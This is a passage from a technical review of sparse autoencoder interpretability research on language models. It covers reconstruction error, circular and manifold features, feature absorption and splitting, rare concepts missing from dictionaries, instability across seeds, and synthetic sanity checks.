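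Gurnee also suggested that random points may be a poor comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, and 500 of them barely affect the model's output. About half of a random error's squared length then lies in those 500 dimensions. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a random error would raise it about half as much as an error of the same length confined to the dimensions that matter. By the same reasoning, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require 55 to 78 per cent of the dimensions to have little effect.

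In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment with a fairer comparison. They moved the original activation by the length of the SAE's error, in the direction of the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is a mixture of features. They also tried differences between artificial activations with the same variances and correlations as real ones. Both kinds of shift generally did about as much damage as the SAE's error. The match was nearly exact for the artificial differences in layer 6, but it varied considerably between layers.

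SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful for their size, but they are clearly more harmful than undirected noise, because they lie along directions in which activations normally vary and to which the model responds. The damage is not evidence of which concepts the errors contain, since the artificial vectors did similar damage without representing anything in particular.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to think that a list of active latents is incomplete. Real activations tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output. Artificial activations assembled from SAE latents lacked these plateaus, even when their statistics and geometry imitated those of real activations.

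### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error directly. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each dictionary, they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation x:

x − SAE(x) ≈ Bx

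They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. The score, R², is the share of the error's variance that the prediction accounts for.

A small example shows why a linear prediction of the error is informative. Suppose the third number in an activation measures how strongly a text concerns chemistry, and the dictionary has no latent for chemistry. The third number in the error then equals the third number in the activation, so a matrix that copies it predicts the error perfectly. If the dictionary instead has a chemistry latent that activates only above a strength of 1, the error is 0.9 when the true strength is 0.9 and zero when it is 1.1, and no linear map can reproduce this jump.

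The linear map B, applied to the activation x, predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error, and about half in a typical case. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx, the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a weighted sum of the activation's entries accounting for 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. The linear error cannot be explained by reconstructions that are merely too short. In that case Bx would point almost exactly along x, but the cosine of the angle between them was only about 0.5.

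In the middle layers, wider dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a given sparsity. For example, if a wider dictionary reduces the unexplained variance from 20 to 15 per cent and the nonlinear part stays at 10, the linear share of the error falls from a half to a third. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also shrank somewhat with width, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

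Larger dictionaries had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. So if a dictionary reconstructs a passage badly, a larger one of the same kind probably will too.

### Missing features and mistakes by the SAE

To explain these patterns, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which no small set of directions can describe. The error then has the form

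error = missing features + dense component + introduced error

The introduced error comes from the SAE getting its own latents' directions or strengths wrong. They suggest that the linear error is mostly missing features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. This would explain why only the linear error shrinks as the dictionary learns more features.

A test of the method used artificial activations made from a dictionary's own latents, so that latents could be hidden and known amounts of noise added. The estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without noise. It therefore depends on real activations resembling the dictionary's latents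 in ways that nobody fully understands.

Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, where the two parts were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59 per cent for the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automatic test of interpretability. Both differences fit the proposal, but they are small, and neither SAE explained half the variance in its target.

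The linear and nonlinear parts of the error both matter to the model's predictions, even if the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear part. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more than expected.

If poor encoding caused the nonlinear error, a better encoder should reduce it. An SAE's encoder computes every latent's strength in a single step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that keeps the dictionary's directions fixed and searches for the few latents that best reconstruct each activation. With the same number of active latents, pursuit reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They suspect pursuit mainly corrects easy linear errors, such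 as strengths that are too low.

Introduced error could still come from slightly wrong directions, which pursuit doesn't change. It could also come from the limit on active latents, because keeping only 60 latents is a nonlinear step even if they are the best 60.

They also tried to predict the error in layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. These reconstructions accounted for 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 per cent of the total error.

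### An error that carries grammar

Some of the information in the error is useful to the model. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* tested Gemma 2 2B on sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model has to continue with "go" rather than "goes". The paper first identified a circuit, a set of latents and error terms that together produce the right verb form. Replacing the errors in the residual stream with their averages stopped the circuit from working. Restoring a small group of latents in later layers repaired it completely.

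The errors therefore seem to carry information that later latents depend on. In the circuit diagram, the most important error term, in layer 17, directly affects a latent for plural subjects in layer 18. One hypothesis is that the model builds a feature over several layers, and the earlier dictionaries have no latent for the partly built version. A more mundane explanation is that the errors keep activations within their normal range, so removing them disrupts later layers regardless of what information the errors contain.

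These results are preliminary. An example circuit of about 1,000 parts worked well on about half the sentences and failed almost completely on the others, even though the team kept only sentences where the model was confident. The team also trained linear probes on the error terms to look for logical combinations of simpler features, but the results were inconclusive.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

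An SAE gives each latent a single direction, but some concepts occupy several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that the days of the week form a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to count forward from one day or month to another.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), counting forward one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees. Two latents along the axes can rebuild Tuesday exactly, with strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, which add up to 1.40. A latent that points at Tuesday needs a strength of only 1. The usual sparsity penalty increases with total strength, so training favours a separate latent for each day over a few latents that describe the whole circle.

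*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) generalises this result, proving that adding directions can lower the penalised loss even when the existing ones already span the feature. The proof covers only this penalty, so it doesn't show that the same is true of TopK dictionaries.

They also derive a lower bound on the number of latents, N, that a feature requires:

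N ≥ C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here d is the number of dimensions the feature occupies, k is the number of latents allowed to fire, t is the length of the activation, ε is the permitted error and C is a constant. For a full circle of radius 1 with one latent firing at a time, N evenly spaced latents have a worst-case error of sin(180°/N). Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. For a five-dimensional feature, the bound grows 10,000-fold when the permitted error shrinks tenfold.

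The bound no longer applies once k, the number of latents that can fire, reaches d, the dimension of the feature, because a few fixed directions can then reconstruct the whole feature. Dictionaries commonly allow 50 or more latents to fire, so the bound doesn't explain why they would split a two-dimensional circle. The sparsity penalty is a more likely cause.

Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), in which each unit is a group of directions and the sparsity limit applies to the number of active groups. They compared it with an ordinary SAE on month names in Mistral 7B. Of the SAE's 77 latents that responded to months, the top 12 carried 28 per cent of the total activation. Two of SASA's eight groups carried 67 per cent of the total group strength, and one of them contained all the months in calendar order. These percentages should be compared with care, because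 an even spread would give 12 of 77 latents 16 per cent and two of eight groups 25 per cent. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, specialised units replaced broader ones less often in SASA than in ordinary SAEs. At matched budgets in GPT-2, however, SASA reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the question to manifolds, by which they mean curved, low-dimensional shapes that representations appear to follow. Besides weekdays, they found such shapes for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish these ways for a dictionary to represent one:

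- In capture, a small fixed group of latents describes the whole shape.
- In shattering, separate latents cover separate regions.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents fire and no compact group accounts for the whole.

In a test with 48 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions, TopK dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Fewer caused shattering, and more caused dilution. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active latents. On average, all five were in the diluted regime, needing many more latents to describe a manifold than it has dimensions. To represent years, most dictionaries used some latents that fired on the same final digit in every decade and others that indicated the decade, so examining one of these latents alone would not reveal a representation of time.

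Latents that belong together often point in unrelated directions, so comparing directions failed to group them. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents fire together or exclude each other. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a previously unknown manifold for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They consider this method unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but still think it is the best available.

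The weekday circle may be less continuous than it looks. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) moved activations around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The results also cast doubt on an earlier suggestion that positions between two days represent the time of day. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and a phrase such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours.

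So one latent per day may be a reasonable description of weekdays, although seven separate labels don't express the order of the days. Bhalla and colleagues saw the output change smoothly when they moved activations between days, but they worked in a later layer. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes late in the network, where they expect activations to represent the coming output more than the day itself. Their result doesn't show whether one latent per value is a reasonable description of years or temperatures.

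Splitting a circle among many latents makes it harder to interpret but need not add to the reconstruction error. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a dictionary must preserve the shape of activations to reconstruct them accurately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that a curved shape can require more latents for a finer approximation without leaving error that persists however many are added. Curved concepts can therefore account for some of the error in a dictionary of a given size, but they don't by themselves explain why the error seems to level off as dictionaries grow.

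### Editing a latent without losing the error

The simplest way to edit a latent is to decode the changed values z′ and pass the result to the model:

h′ = b + Dz′

This discards the reconstruction error along with the original value, so the output reflects both changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes to the original activation h:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

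The French question from the two-dimensional example shows the effect. Only the French latent fired, at 1.4, which left an error of (0, −0.8). The table shows the results of applying the same probe for questions.

| Edit | Resulting activation | Probe's probability of a question |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.4, −0.8) | 0.88 |
| French latent unchanged, error discarded | (1.4, 0) | 0.12 |
| French latent off, error discarded | (0, 0) | 0.12 |
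| French latent off, error kept | (0, −0.8) | 0.88 |

A researcher using the simple method would see the question disappear when the French latent was switched off, and might conclude that the latent carries information about questions. The second row shows that the question disappears even without editing the latent. This comparison, called a null edit, is an easy way to catch the mistake. In a large model, the damage from discarding the error is the loss gap, which can easily exceed the effect of one latent.

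Switching off the French latent while keeping the error does not remove French completely. The true strength of French in this example is 2, but the latent's value is only 1.4, so the remaining 0.6 stays in the error. If switching off a latent leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the model may be using what is left of the concept in the error. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that the edited activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces. They suggest replacing a latent's value with one that occurs naturally and comparing the effect with edits of equal size elsewhere.

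### Looking for knowledge in the error

A concept missing from the latents may still be in the reconstruction error. If it is in the part of the error that is a linear function of the original activation x, written Bx, a linear probe on x can detect it. A probe with weights w on Bx computes w · (Bx) = (Bᵀw) · x, which is also a linear probe on x. Someone with labelled examples can therefore search for the concept without separating out the error first.

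A successful probe on the whole error is harder to interpret. When a latent fires too weakly, some of its concept stays in the error, so a probe could detect French there even though the dictionary has a French latent. To show that the dictionary has lost a concept, researchers need to compare a probe on the reconstruction with one on the original activation. Without labelled examples, they can still look for tokens with unusually large errors and read those passages for something the active latents do not represent.

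## Known facts missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary

SAE training minimises an average error, so rare concepts have little influence on it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on the middle layer of its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

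### How Anthropic searched for concepts

The researchers gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the explanation was specific to the concept. For Feynman, "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" was just specific enough to count, but "Mid-20th century physicists" was not.

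The 60 per cent figure is rough because this search can miss a latent that ranks sixth, fires on an earlier token or has a poor explanation. It can also overcount, because a latent for only part of a concept counted as a success.

Templeton and colleagues also point out that the reconstructed activation can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some of the missing boroughs may be represented this way, but a researcher would have to know which combination of latents to look for.

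### The frequency threshold

The team then tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common names almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not, with roughly the same frequency threshold in every category.

A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents. A latent counted as alive if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

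| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | 1 divided by the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. Templeton and colleagues add that if each concept must appear a fixed number of times during SAE training, the training data must grow in proportion to the dictionary. If the same share of latents stayed alive, reaching a billion alive latents would then take 85 times as many latents and 85 times as much data as the largest dictionary, or about 7,300 times the compute.

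"Scaling Monosemanticity" speculates that the rule comes from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. If a dictionary covers the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

It is unclear how much of this pattern comes from the SAE. Its training data closely resembled Sonnet's, so concepts that were rare in one dataset were also rare in the other. The SAE may have failed to learn a direction that exists in the model, or the model may represent rare concepts less distinctly. Sonnet's ability to list the boroughs shows that the information is in the model, but not that each borough has its own direction in the middle layer.

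### Why rare facts lose

The training loss itself gives a reason to expect a threshold. Suppose that on some tokens the reconstruction error includes a component of length s in one direction. A new latent along that direction, firing at strength z, reduces that part of the squared error from s² to (s − z)² and adds λz to the sparsity penalty. The best strength is s − λ/2, which lowers the loss on each of those tokens by (s − λ/2)². If the latent fires on a fraction f of all tokens, the average loss falls by

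f × (s − λ/2)²

When the penalty is small, this is about f × s², the frequency multiplied by the squared length that the latent explains. The table uses assumed numbers to compare two possible latents, with activations scaled to an average squared length of 1.

| Possible latent | Frequency f | Squared length explained | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare fact | 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A refinement of a common concept | 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

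The refinement reduces the training loss 50 times as much as the rare fact does, even though the fact explains 200 times as much of the activation whenever it occurs. The two would reduce the loss equally if the fact appeared once in 2 million tokens instead of once in 100 million.

Anthropic's dictionaries contain refinements of this kind. The smallest has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, even though the search found no latent for about 40 per cent of London's boroughs. Larger dictionaries also pick up new concepts. The two larger ones have a group of earthquake latents, while the smallest has none near its San Francisco latent.

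The formula also favours strong features over weak ones, because s is squared. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) observed this tendency in GPT-2 small and reproduced it in toy models. They also found that SAEs tend to split what seems to be a single concept across many latents.

Competition for latents can't fully explain the missing facts, because about 22 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead and therefore available. Rare facts probably also provide too little training signal. The 40 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4 dictionary would contain the fact in the table only about 400 times. Even a latent that learned this fact would usually be counted as dead, because a sample of 10 million tokens would probably not contain the fact.

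### Splitting: two latents for the letter L

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones, as with San Francisco. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letter of a word, a concept for which the right answer is always known. They used Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents per layer. The model saw examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then had to complete the same sentence for another word.

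For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the letter's words on which it fires. No dictionary matched the probes. Latents in very sparse dictionaries tended to have high precision but low recall. Latents in less sparse dictionaries missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

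In one dictionary, the letter L had two latents, one for lower case and one for upper case. To detect such splits automatically, Chanin and colleagues gave a probe the best latent for a letter, then the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and the distinction between them can be useful.

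### Absorption: a latent for S that misses "short"

Absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3, one latent appeared to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead.

This second latent pointed slightly in the direction of the S probe, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the latent's component along the S direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" latent had absorbed the information that the word starts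 with S.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty rewards this. Let S be the direction for "starts with S" and W the direction for the word "short", perpendicular and both of length 1. Most words beginning with S then have the activation S, and "short" has S + W. A number δ, from 0 to 1, sets the amount of absorption:

| | Measures along | Adds to the reconstruction | Strength on "short" |
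|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent | S − δW | S | 1 − δ |
| "Short" latent | W | W + δS | 1 |

The reconstructed activation for "short" is (1 − δ)S + W + δS = S + W, which is exact for every value of δ. But the total strength is 2 − δ, so it falls from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption. Training can therefore turn off the S latent on this word to lower the penalty without making the reconstruction less accurate.

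In this proof, full absorption lengthens the direction of the "short" latent from 1 to 1.41. Anthropic's penalty accounts for this by multiplying each latent's strength by the length of its direction. The total for "short" is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less than if length were ignored.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a simulation, where they trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, as "short" does with "starts with S", the SAE learned the absorbed solution. So absorption does not require superposition or a shortage of latents.

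Absorption can be partial if the broader feature varies in strength, so weak activation can be as misleading as no activation. In one simulation, the broader feature's latent fired at only 0.22 when the broader and narrower features were both present at strength 1, and it stopped firing when the broader feature fell to 0.75.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so adding latents to cover rarer concepts may make the general latents less reliable. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where all of a letter's main latents fail to activate and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. They also stop counting at layer 17, because by then Gemma has moved the spelling information to another token.

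Absorption may also affect how well a model performs when reconstructions replace its activations. He and colleagues found that their 65,000-latent dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B's attention outputs preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than their 16,000-latent dictionaries at the same sparsity. They suggested splitting and absorption as possible causes but did not test this.

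The danger for implicit knowledge is a false negative, as when the French latent stays off on French recipes. If a latent for Hackney has absorbed the general concept of a London borough, the general latent will stay off when a user mentions Hackney. Someone who watches only the general latent for hints of where the user lives will miss this one, although the activation still contains the information.

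### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines the random values from which an SAE starts training. If dictionaries recovered a model's own list of features, different seeds should lead to nearly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order.

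The latents were paired one to one to maximise the average cosine between partners, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). Only 42 per cent of latents met this standard. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent did.

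Training more dictionaries produced matches for some of the unmatched latents, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. Its closest match in the second dictionary fired on characters inside longer words. A single training run can evidently miss specialised concepts that another run finds.

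The latents that fired least often usually appeared in only one dictionary, although some that fired frequently did too. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. ReLU dictionaries with the usual sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries did, even at the same sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had about a 75 per cent chance of closely matching one in another run. Their dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and were trained on a different model, which may explain much of the difference.

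Most unstable latents, which had a match in at most 5 per cent of runs, seem to matter little. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents, which had a match in at least 95 per cent of runs. Removing unstable latents raised the reconstruction error and the next-token loss much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Explanations of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments more often (39 per cent, against 11 per cent for stable ones).

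If a latent has no match in another dictionary, that dictionary may still capture the same information. Suppose one dictionary has three perpendicular latents, and another has a latent pointing equally along all three. Its cosine similarity with each is 0.58, so it counts as unmatched, although the first dictionary can reconstruct it exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale, where individual unstable latents changed between runs but together covered much the same region of activation space.

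This is reassuring about common patterns in text, but it is weak evidence about rare facts. A latent that fires on 0.18 per cent of tokens fires 180,000 times as often as one for a fact that appears once in 100 million tokens. A latent with little effect on the average loss may also still be important for rare knowledge, since losing a rare fact would hardly change the average.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started new dictionaries from the most reproducible latents. After brief retraining, these dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed activations almost as well. This is useful for getting a dependable set of latents, but selecting for reproducibility could remove latents like the one for court citations. Searching the whole pool would make more sense for finding rare knowledge.

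### No dictionary size gives a final list

Choosing a different dictionary size does not solve the problem either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete list of indivisible features.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved its performance, so they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others could replace latents in the smaller dictionary that already behaved similarly. A larger dictionary therefore contains both new concepts, like Anthropic's earthquake latents, and new versions of old ones, like its San Francisco latents.

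The larger dictionary's latents are not basic units either. The team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latents' decoder directions, and many of them broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. Chanin and colleagues cite related work in which a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

A meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, so the parts it finds may not be the model's basic units either. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. For example, a small dictionary may be better for detecting text about physicists, and a large one for detecting text about Einstein.

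### Nested dictionaries against absorption

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general latents intact. They divide one dictionary into nested groups, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 10,000 and the whole set, and each group learns to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. The smallest group has to reconstruct the whole activation with few latents, which encourages it to learn general concepts.

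The "short" example shows why this should reduce absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On the word "short", this group rebuilds only (1 − δ)S, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption therefore adds δ² to the error and takes λδ off the simple penalty. The loss is lowest at δ = λ/2, which is 0.05 when λ is 0.1. Without nesting, training would push δ to 1.

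Two latents that belong to exactly the same groups get no such protection. Nesting also doesn't make rare facts more frequent, so it doesn't solve the coverage problem.

Nesting may reduce disagreement between seeds, however. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and others in which training on increasingly large portions of a dictionary made its latents more consistent between runs. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes another hierarchical design and measures splitting and absorption with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests.

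### Specialised training for rare concepts

Researchers can cover rare concepts without an enormous dictionary by making those concepts more common in the training data. Suppose the fact with a frequency of 10⁻⁸ appears only in chemistry papers, which make up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. In a dictionary trained only on those papers, the fact's frequency is 10⁻⁴ and its saving is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 200 times the saving from a refinement that still saves 10⁻⁷.

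Another option is to change the training objective. Tilted risk replaces the average loss with

(1/t) × ln E[exp(t × loss)]

where E is the average over tokens. A larger t gives more weight to tokens that the dictionary reconstructs badly. If a rare fact adds 0.2 to the loss on its tokens, they receive about exp(0.2t) times the weight of otherwise similar tokens, so a t of about 20 would offset the 50-fold disadvantage in the earlier example. The risk is that tokens with large errors for other reasons, such as noise, gain weight too. Lamsiyah and colleagues credit work by Muhamed and others with using specialised sampling and tilted risk to improve access to rare concepts.

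Makelov and colleagues compared specialised and general dictionaries on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Both kinds had interpretable latents for the task. With some of the specialised dictionaries, the researchers could also edit the names and their order in the model's activations about as effectively as with a dictionary built from the correct labels. The experiment supports training on specialised data in general, but it does not test rare facts because the names in these sentences are common.

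Specialised training requires the user to choose a subject in advance, which is still much less than a probe requires. A dictionary trained on chemistry papers could reveal a fact about chemistry that nobody had thought to label, but it is unlikely to reveal what the model knows about London boroughs.

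## Dictionaries tested against known answers and random controls

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model to check a dictionary against, so researchers build artificial activations from features they chose and see whether an SAE finds them. They also randomise part of the SAE, or the whole language model, and check whether the usual quality scores fall. In recent experiments, SAEs often missed the known features, and the scores often fell very little.

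### Searching for 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, each a random direction of length 1. Every activation is a sum

x = Σ bᵢ × cᵢ × fᵢ

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is a random strength, usually near 1, and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. In the simplest setting, each feature is active with probability 0.00625, independently of the others, so an activation contains 20 features on average.

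They trained four types of SAE on these activations: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which limits active latents across a whole batch of activations rather than for each activation. All four had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matches the data exactly.

JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.8). TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features, so the activations contained enough information to identify them.

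A dictionary can reconstruct well without learning the right directions because, with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 latents add up to nearly the same vector. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents makes training less likely to settle on one of these alternatives.

### Unequal frequencies

The harder setting gives the features very different frequencies, as in real text. The most common feature is active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. The average number of active features is still about 20. All four types of SAE now explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most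 common ones.

Under this distribution, the most common 9 per cent of features make up about 59 per cent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent make up about 99 per cent, so the remaining features hardly affect the average error.

Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries also missed rare concepts, such as some London boroughs, but the model may not have a separate direction for each borough. In the synthetic data, every feature has a direction by construction, so the misses are failures of the SAEs.

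Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not independent, but argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. They also ran tests on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with more structured correlations. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other autoencoder types, while variance explained ranged from 77 to 90 per cent.

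The synthetic activations may be unrealistically crowded, though. Suppose every active feature has strength 1, and an encoder measures each activation along the true directions. Interference from 20 active features gives an absent feature a random reading with a standard deviation of √(20/100) = 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features will then read above 1, twice the number of active features. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions. If that many directions were random and 160 features were active, only about 5 absent features would read above 1. Real features should therefore be much easier to tell apart than the synthetic ones, if they are spread out like random directions and there are no more than 73,728 of them.

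TopK's advantage also seems specific to the synthetic data, because on real activations TopK dictionaries with random parts scored close to trained ones, as the other types did. The synthetic results therefore show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss nearly every feature, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Setting the wrong sparsity

The SAEs in this experiment had the correct number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model. This setting greatly affected recovery in a synthetic experiment with 128 features in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025). Lamsiyah and colleagues report that TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the features (126) with 20 active latents, but 23.4 per cent (30) with 50.

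*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested the effect of giving an SAE too many or too few active latents, using data with an average of 11 active features. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With 18, it mixed some features together but still learned many correct latents. With 5, every latent was wrong to some degree.

Allowing too few active latents can corrupt a dictionary. For example, features A and B are perpendicular, both have strength 1, and B is present in half the cases where A is. Only one latent may fire, at strength 1. If it points along A, the squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. If its direction is A plus half of B, the squared error is always 0.25. Minimizing the error therefore produces the mixed direction, and someone reading this latent will attribute some of B to A.

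"Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs" proposes Group Bias Adaptation, which gives each group of latents a different target firing frequency and adjusts the latents' offsets during training until they fire about that often. Some latents then specialise in rare features. The method recovered all 128 features when the target frequencies covered the features' true range, but only 5 when they did not. Users therefore have to guess how rare the features are, instead of how many are active.

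### A theorem about recovery

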